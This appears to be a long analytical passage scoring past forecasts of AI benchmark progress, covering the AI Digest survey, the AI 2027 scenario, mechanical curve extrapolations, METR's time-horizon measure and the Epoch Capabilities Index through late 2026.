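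The bet is remembered as a win for Yudkowsky, but he too had put the probability of gold well below 50%. Forecasts of the date were also too late. At the time of the exchange, the Metaculus median for a stricter version of the challenge was 2039. Lifland's median was 2047, and after the surprise on MATH he moved it to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

### How far the underestimates go

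In Steinhardt's contest, the largest errors came on tasks with one low score or none, where a new method could raise the record a long way at once. Where forecasters had a series of scores, or had just seen a jump, most errors were within about 5 points and went in both directions. MMLU was the exception, since it had several scores by 2022 and Hypermind's forecast was still 14 points too low. These results support a narrower conclusion than the summary by Sarma and colleagues, who say the contest showed that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

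The underestimates also come from one period and one kind of system, which was improving unusually fast. Open Philanthropy cites an earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters seem to have adjusted after the underestimates. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about right on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

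Forecasters made the same adjustment for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 with a best score of 8%, about where MATH had started. Metaculus users gave a median forecast of 51.9% for the best score before 2026, with a range of 40.1% to 62.5%. The median implied a rise of 44 points within a year, as large as the one on MATH that almost nobody had thought possible. Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts as new scores appear, so part of the expected rise may reflect revisions made late in the year.

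In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A logistic curve through 8% in January 2025 and the crowd's forecast of 51.9% for the end of that year would have reached about 92% by then. A forecaster who had learned from MATH to expect steep curves and had extended this one would have been about 18 points too high. Either the crowd had expected too much or progress slowed in 2026, perhaps because faulty questions keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

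## Coding, computer-use and research tasks

By the end of 2024 forecasters knew about the surprise on MATH, and many had turned to tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only giving an answer. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent edits files and runs programs to fix a bug. On similar tests it breaks into a computer system or operates a desktop. The record on such a test can rise because someone has written better software for an old model. Between November 2024 and April 2025, forecasters published three sets of forecasts for these tests that can now be scored.

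### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest asked its 421 respondents to forecast the best score any system would reach by 31 December 2025 on each of five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time ranged from two minutes to 25 hours, depending on the task. OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and computer-science students completed 72.4% of them. FrontierMath has math problems that require an answer rather than actions on a computer.

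The respondents came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes and with a no-change baseline.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Level error | No-change baseline | Timing error |
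|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 0.53 too low | Slightly too late |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 26 points too low | Too early |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 47 points too low | Too late |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | 48 points too low | Too late |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low | 39 points too low | Slightly too late |

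On the four benchmarks that use percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points and the baseline by 40. Between 127 and 149 respondents per benchmark also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average, 81% of these ranges did contain it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

Respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

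### How much depends on the starting score

Record scores rose while the survey was open, and the organisers had missed one that already existed. The next table repeats the comparison, starting from each score that someone could reasonably have called the latest.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Miss by the no-change baseline | How much smaller the forecast's miss was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, when the survey opened | 26 points | 73% |
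| SWE-bench Verified | 62%, later in December | 19 points | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7%, announced for o3 | 9 points | 23% |
| Cybench | 35%, shown to respondents | 47 points | 57% |
| Cybench | 45%, scored by OpenAI's o1 | 37 points | 46% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, when the survey opened | 39 points | 98% |
| FrontierMath | 24%, announced for o3 | 17 points | 96% |

Dean and Lifland did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem. A programmer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests for choosing the best of five attempts. The eventual score, 80.9%, came from one attempt per problem, as the survey required, so 62% is the fair starting score for people who answered late.

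The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost perfect only because it fell between two groups that had erred in opposite directions, which is also why the choice of starting score seems to make no difference. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, which puts the two medians near 11% and 51%. The early group's error was only about a fifth smaller than that of a baseline starting at 2%, and the late group's was 40% smaller than that of a baseline starting at 24%.

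AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. A different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a different median and a worse score, even if each person's forecast had been the same.

### What the respondents relied on

A few dozen people explained their answers. Those who had expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench were wrong, since the record came from an AI company. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic adapted 39 of the 40 tasks and that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those.

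On SWE-bench Verified, people who reasoned about the curve forecast scores that were too high. Some argued that a score already at 72% was on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the test's ceiling, which they put near 90%. Others expected gains because companies were tuning their models specifically for this test. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since the models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems.

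The OSWorld forecasts depended on how people understood the tasks. Those who gave high forecasts saw an engineering problem that more work would solve, while those who gave low ones thought a system would have to interpret images of the screen, which language models did badly. Much of OSWorld can be done without looking at the screen, though few people knew this at the time. On RE-Bench, the respondents with mid-range forecasts said they had extrapolated from past progress, but they arrived at different numbers, apparently because they had started from different data.

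Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores slightly less accurately than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which expects fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench, where progress was fast, and each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they had forecast.

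### The *AI 2027* scenario

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. The project described its account of 2025 and 2026 as "heavily informed by extrapolating straight lines" for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, so its numbers are judgements informed by trends. In two footnotes, *AI 2027* made forecasts that can be scored, predicting that agents in mid-2025 would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld.

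*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75% by mid-July 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. On that reading, the scenario's forecast was at least four months too early, rather than at least half a year.

The AI Futures Project later graded itself and set the forecast of 85% against a starting score of 72% and an outcome of 74.5%. On those figures the forecast missed by 10.5 points, and assuming no change would have missed by only 2.5. But the comparison looks uneven. The 72% matches OpenAI's figure for o3, which allowed several attempts per problem, while the 74.5% is Claude Opus 4.1's score with one attempt. Using the same rule at both ends gives a different picture:

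- With one attempt per problem, the record was about 65% in April and 74.5% in August. The forecast missed by 10.5 points and the no-change baseline by 9.5.
- With several attempts, the record was about 70% in April and 80% in August. The forecast missed by 5 points and the baseline by 10.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from October 2025, used the looser rule. It notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% on 29 September and concludes that the scenario was only weeks behind. A commenter objected that these scores rely on a private scoring model that picks the best attempt and may not work on other software, and that they had risen by only 1.8 points in four months. The objection seems right, and it matches the rule that AI Digest used, under which the forecast was no better than assuming that nothing would change.

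Extrapolating earlier scores gives a forecast only a little below the scenario's 85%, so most of the scenario's error came from the trend itself. Another commenter on wingspan's post listed the one-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models, which were 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. These lie almost exactly on a straight line rising 3.5 points a month, which gives 83% for the end of August. Fitting the same scores on the logit scale gives 81%. Both forecasts look only three months ahead from a very smooth series, yet both are at least 6 points too high.

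The OSWorld forecast is harder to score because the test's makers released a major revision in July 2025. That month, wingspan put the record at 45.2%, about 20 points short of the forecast, but Epoch AI warns that comparisons over time are of uncertain value. On the revised tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, and a system that ran ten attempts per task reached 70% on 3 October. Scores can't be converted between versions, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 36% on the new one while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. The same problem affects the survey, whose starting score of 24.5% came from the old tasks.

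The project's overall grade, that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, covers much more than benchmarks. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, and others concern revenue, company valuations and how much AI speeds up research. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers the lower figures so that computing power doesn't dominate. That is reasonable, but the choice of method changes the grade by up to 26 percentage points. The team had also expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, which it has said ran faster than its median forecast.

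### A mechanical forecast for January 2026

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts in February 2025 for agents in a plain set-up and for well-tuned agents. The public records come from tuned agents, so they can be used to check only the forecasts for well-tuned agents. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into tuning the agents.

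The table scores these forecasts and the two from *AI 2027*, using the records at the end of December 2025 as the outcomes for January 2026.

| Who and when | Data and method | Value forecast | Outcome | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Benchmark and computing trends, trend-informed judgement | SWE-bench Verified, 85% by the end of August 2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high | At least four months too early |
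| The same | The same | OSWorld, 65% by the end of August 2025 | 45% in July on the old tasks, 62% in late September on the new ones | Up to 20 points too high | At least a month too early |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Release dates, Chatbot Arena ratings and scores, mechanical extrapolation | SWE-bench Verified, 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | 6 points too high | Too early |
| The same | The same | Cybench, 66% in January 2026 | 82% | 16 points too low | About half a year too late |
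| The same | The same, with eight models' scores | RE-Bench, 0.73 in January 2026 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low | About a year too late |

The timing errors in the last two rows come from other dates that Pimpale and colleagues published. They expected Cybench to reach 90% around December 2026, and a straight line on a logit scale from their January forecast to that point passes 82% in about July. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026, but a system had passed that score by the end of 2025. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, but OpenAI stopped endorsing the test that February, so later scores on it mean less.

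On the two percentage benchmarks, the live forecast's root-mean-square error was about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. That is respectable, because the live forecast covered eleven months and some of the backtest's windows covered only two. Two benchmarks are too few to show whether the method becomes less accurate over longer periods.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through larger training runs, just as companies were starting to train models to reason at length. The forecasts did prove too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, but they were too high on SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that developers had put more effort into tuning agents for some benchmarks than for others. They had already done a great deal of tuning for SWE-bench Verified by early 2025,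 and the gap between plain and tuned agents was 33 points in the forecast. On Cybench the gap was only 11 points, which Pimpale and colleagues attributed to a lack of effort on that benchmark. A curve fitted to scores from such lightly tuned agents leaves out the gains that come from later tuning.

### People and curves over one year

Survey respondents and Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on the same tests for almost the same date, and made their forecasts within three months of each other, so human judgment and curve extrapolation can be compared directly. On SWE-bench Verified, survey respondents forecast 88% and the curve gave 87%, while the actual score was 81%. On Cybench, the forecasts were 62% and 66%, and the actual score was 82%. Averaged over the two tests, survey respondents missed by 14 points and the curve by 11, while a baseline that assumed no change from the starting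 scores of 62% and 45% missed by 28. Both methods were useful, and the difference between them is too small to mean anything.

Respondents who ignored the Cybench trend because the tasks looked hard made a reasoning error, but the best available extrapolation would have moved their forecasts only 4 points closer to the outcome, leaving them 16 points short.

RE-Bench is the only benchmark on which people clearly beat the curve, missing by 0.03 while the curve missed by 0.40. The respondents knew that a system given 128 attempts per task had already scored 0.61, and many expected developers to work hard on such tasks. The curve was based on neither. A crowd of only 16 forecasters did less well on the same question, predicting 0.93 on Metaculus' *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024).

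Nobody published a curve for OSWorld, but the survey gave respondents two record scores, 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. A logit line through them gives 54% for the end of 2025, which is less accurate than the respondents' forecast of 60%. If the second record dates from two months earlier, the line gives 70%, which is much more accurate. With so few points, the result depends more on the date assigned to one score than on whether a person or a formula makes the forecast.

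Forecasts for agent tasks missed in both directions in 2025, but in 2026 they have mostly been too low. The AI Futures Project graded its scenario as too fast, but a few months later its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that agentic coding had progressed faster than the project expected. Ajeya Cotra, whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, wrote within weeks of publishing her 2026 forecasts that she had underestimated AI again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026 was also too low.

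## The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

When AI systems approach the top score on a test, forecasters have to switch to a harder one and fit a new curve to only a few points. Researchers have built two scales to avoid this. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Neither scale has a fixed maximum, and forecasters have extrapolated both.

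### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says METR chose length as its measure of difficulty because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long chains of actions than with any single step. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

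The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

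p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a system with a two-hour 50% horizon should succeed on 88% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

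A system with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a system works.

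The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every system's horizon in the same direction.

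### The March 2025 forecast

Kwa and colleagues forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, provided the results carried over to real work. The revised version of their paper puts a one-month horizon, which they count as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Those dates haven't arrived yet, but the same trend also implies a time horizon for every earlier date.

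When the forecast came out, the longest horizon in METR's data was 56 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* lists as released on 24 February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later, on 24 November, and Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. The forecast for that day depends on how many doublings fit into the 273 days.

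| Doubling time | Doublings in 273 days | Forecast | Compared with 4.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no-change baseline) | 0 | 0.9 hours | 3.9 hours too low |
| Seven months, METR's headline rate | 1.3 | 2.3 hours | 2.5 hours too low |
| 196 days, METR's later long-run fit | 1.4 | 2.5 hours | 2.4 hours too low |
| 109 days, METR's fit to models since 2024 | 2.5 | 5.3 hours | 0.5 hours too high |

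The time horizon grows by doubling, so forecast errors are better measured in doublings than in hours. The 196-day trend was about one doubling too low and the no-change baseline was 2.4 doublings too low, so the trend's error was about 60% smaller. The trend would have reached 4.8 hours in early June 2026, six months after a system did.

The near-perfect last row is a backtest, because METR published the 196-day and 109-day figures in January 2026, after it had measured Opus 4.5. A forecaster in March 2025 had much vaguer figures. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, METR's original report had mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, based on six models. Those rates give 3.2 to 7.5 hours for November 2025. That range contains the outcome but is too wide to be much of a forecast.

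By August there was better evidence for a faster pace. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days before that. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at the 135-day rate gives 4.0 hours for Opus 4.5, much closer to the measured value than the long-run trend's prediction. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that the horizon would reach eight hours by that August. This was the fastest scenario in circulation, and it was more than three times the actual horizon.

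The long-run 196-day trend was probably too slow for 2025, though the margin is small. METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours, which covers every row of the table except the baseline. METR then remeasured both models on a larger set of tasks and estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5. Starting from 60 minutes, the trend gives 2.6 hours, just below that interval.

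### The January 2026 revision

That larger set was Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, some because their instructions were confusing and some because a system could score well without doing the task. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, the switch alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78, although METR concluded that the changed tasks and random variation between runs mattered more than the software.

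| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row means little, because METR could not rerun the three oldest models and carried their old values over. In the other rows the doubling time fell by about a fifth. Estimates for older systems fell, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, while those for newer systems rose, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Extending the since-2023 trend by one year would have multiplied the horizon by 4.6 before the revision and by 6.9 after it, although no new AI system accounted for the difference.

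Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using its makers' estimates of how long each repair takes. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates understate how long an outside contractor would need for the easier repairs.

### Measurements above sixteen hours

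A time horizon is easy to measure when the test has many tasks both shorter and longer than it. Once a system solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond any in the test.

The longest tasks then give little information about a system's horizon. Under the formula, with β at 0.86, a system with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of eight-hour tasks and one with a 32-hour horizon on 77%, so doubling the horizon raises the success rate by only 12 points. With 31 such tasks in the test, chance in METR's selection of tasks can move the rate by about 9 points. People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31, so the lengths of the others are estimates.

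Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, made the problem clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 109 days, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month later METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the model "roughly on-trend", based partly on information from Anthropic.

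Longer tasks may not fully solve this. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the time horizon is still a meaningful concept at several weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of a single fault, but a month-long project breaks naturally into parts, and most year-long projects may be bundles of shorter ones. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If long projects are mostly bundles, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and going from a month to a year would be a much smaller advance than going from one hour to 12. Cotra thinks splitting up projects this way probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

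METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks are far longer than the original ones and that some are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

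These figures can be used to test the doubling times METR had published that January. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a doubling time of 196 days gives 19 hours by 20 November 2026, 131 days gives 36 hours, and 89 days gives about 89 hours. If a working week is taken as 40 hours, the 131-day rate, which was fitted to models since 2023, did best. The long-run rate of 196 days was too slow for the second year running. The 89-day rate may have been less wrong than it looks, because GPT-6 Astra came out before the update and each week earlier lowers that forecast by about 5%.

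A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, amounts to a tenfold increase a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, named for this pace, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that this shift would end. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, though the forecast covers another year. If the pace holds, the horizon will reach 167 hours in about July 2027, a year before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues gave.

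### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence she also gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours, which she expected METR would be unable to measure precisely. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.8 hours and extended the long-run trend to get slightly under 20 hours by 31 December. She raised that to 24 because the recent pace might be faster than that trend.

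Opus 4.6 reached half of her 24-hour forecast within weeks. In March she wrote that 24 hours was now implausibly low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

Her January forecast was closer to the November figure. That figure, 40 hours, is 0.7 doublings above her January median of 24 hours and 1.3 doublings below her March guess of 100. A no-change forecast was three doublings too low, so the January median's error was about a quarter as large. The outcome fell at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast. The March guess could still prove more accurate than this comparison suggests, because the year has some weeks left and METR's new tasks are more open-ended than those she had in mind, which may lower the measured horizon. Still, she raised her forecast more than fourfold after a single measurement whose interval ran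 from 5 to 66 hours, while warning readers not to take that measurement literally.

### Whether the curve was about to flatten

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani challenged METR's use of an exponential curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons and release dates of 15 frontier models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper, and its growth slows after that point. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

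Most of that advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve misses a 170-minute horizon by 20 minutes and predicts one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. The first error is 12% and the second is thirtyfold, but in squared minutes the first counts about 400 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 12% error counts the same for every model. Ge and the Bastanis acknowledge that the two kinds of fit are not fairly comparable.

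They also fitted a model that multiplies a system's basic ability by a factor for reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. The fit puts the steepest point of the basic ability curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. In this view, steady exponential growth is a succession of S-curves, each rising as the one before flattens, and growth stops if new breakthroughs stop.

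METR had already given two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It saw no sign of slowing, and early data don't determine the curve's ceiling, a point Sandberg and colleagues also made. The second reason is stronger, because Ge and the Bastanis had shown that a curve with a bend could fit the same time horizons closely.

Later measurements settle the simple version of the dispute. The paper's logistic curve is steepest in June 2025, when the longest horizon was about 100 minutes. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its steepest point, so this one levels off at somewhat over three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was above that ceiling, but its interval was too wide to rule the curve out. METR added that estimate to the chart on 19 December, seven weeks before the paper's date. The later estimate for Opus 4.6 did rule the curve out, because the lower end of its interval was above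 five hours. By November 2026 the horizon was more than ten times the ceiling.

The two-part model's projection was also too low. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Extending the 196-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about 5.4 hours for early July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours by February. This doesn't refute the underlying idea, because Ge and the Bastanis expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. The growth in 2026 could be attributed to a new breakthrough, and horizons alone can't test the idea without some way to identify breakthroughs other than by faster growth. They also urged others to check both kinds of curve against new data. So far, METR has been right about the shape, but its headline doubling time was about twice as long as it should have been.

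### How much the analysis matters

Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested whether METR's statistical choices had produced the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. In place of that straight line, they fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method.

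The spline is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour are only slightly harder for an AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

This affects forecasts that start in 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Part of the growth over the next two years came from crossing the flat stretch, so horizons overstate how much ability improved in that period. If ability had improved steadily, horizon growth should have slowed once systems passed 30 minutes, but it sped up. The horizon took about two years to grow from 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, and only nine more months to reach 5.3 hours. That suggests a real acceleration in 2025, which METR's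 chart, if anything, understates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, because their method does not use release dates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although some lengths are guesses, some rest on one or two successful attempts, and the averages leave out people who failed. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

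The slope is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Even the factor of 2.3 has little effect on dates when growth is fast. It equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be checked with the public data. Their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would then be even shorter.

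The doubling time depends little on how researchers time people, but it does depend on which tasks they include. The January 2026 revision changed it by a fifth, and using SWE-bench Verified halved it. The choice of starting year matters even more. On the revised tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024.

### How the ECI puts models and tests on one scale

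The time horizon still depends on one collection of tasks. The ECI avoids this by combining many tests, including some that the newest models have outgrown and some that older models never took. It uses item-response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. The theory gives each test a difficulty and each model an ability, and the gap between them determines the expected score. In its simplest form,

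score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This links models that have no test in common. Suppose model A takes only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken (5% expected) | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | not taken (98% expected) | 73% | 4 |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, model A's 50% means an ability of 0, and model B's 88% means an ability of 2. B scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 3. Model C's 73% on the hard test then means an ability of 4. The formula also gives the missing scores. Real data never fit this neatly, so a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. It can also let some tests separate strong from weak models more sharply than others.

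In January 2026 the ECI covered 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, and the curve continues without a break as long as enough models have been tested on both the old and new ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this makes the result harder to interpret. A person who has written software can understand a horizon of five hours, but an ECI of 154 has to be translated back into scores to be meaningful, because the index's zero point and the size of a point are conventions.

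The ECI rises roughly linearly while the time horizon rises exponentially, but the two trends reflect the same kind of growth. In METR's formula, success depends on the logarithm of the horizon, so each fixed gain in ability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor.

### Forecasts on the ECI

Ho and colleagues had backtested a straight-line extrapolation of the ECI, and Cotra made a live forecast of the same kind in January 2026. The record was then 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. She forecast 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly on the line. She also used the ECI to forecast scores on individual benchmarks. She estimated that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original three tiers of FrontierMath, but forecast 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. For benchmarks far from saturation, she forecast the score the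 ECI implied.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Cotra's forecast of 169 was therefore 5 points too low, compared with 20 for the no-change baseline. The record reached her forecast at least seven weeks before the end of the year, and the forecast would have been exactly right on 8 November. The size of the error depends heavily on the scoring date, because one release raised the record by a third of a year's expected growth.

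| Who and when | Data and method | Value forecast | Outcome | Level error | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Horizons of frontier models since 2019, mechanical extrapolation | 2.3–2.5 hours in late November 2025 | 4.8 hours | About 2.4 hours (one doubling) too low | Six to eight months too late |
| Cotra, January 2026 | METR's horizons, trend-informed judgement | 24 hours at end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | 16 hours (0.7 doublings) too low | At least six weeks too late |
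| Cotra, March 2026 | The same, with Opus 4.6 | Over 100 hours at end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | At least 60 hours (1.3 doublings) too high so far | Too early so far |
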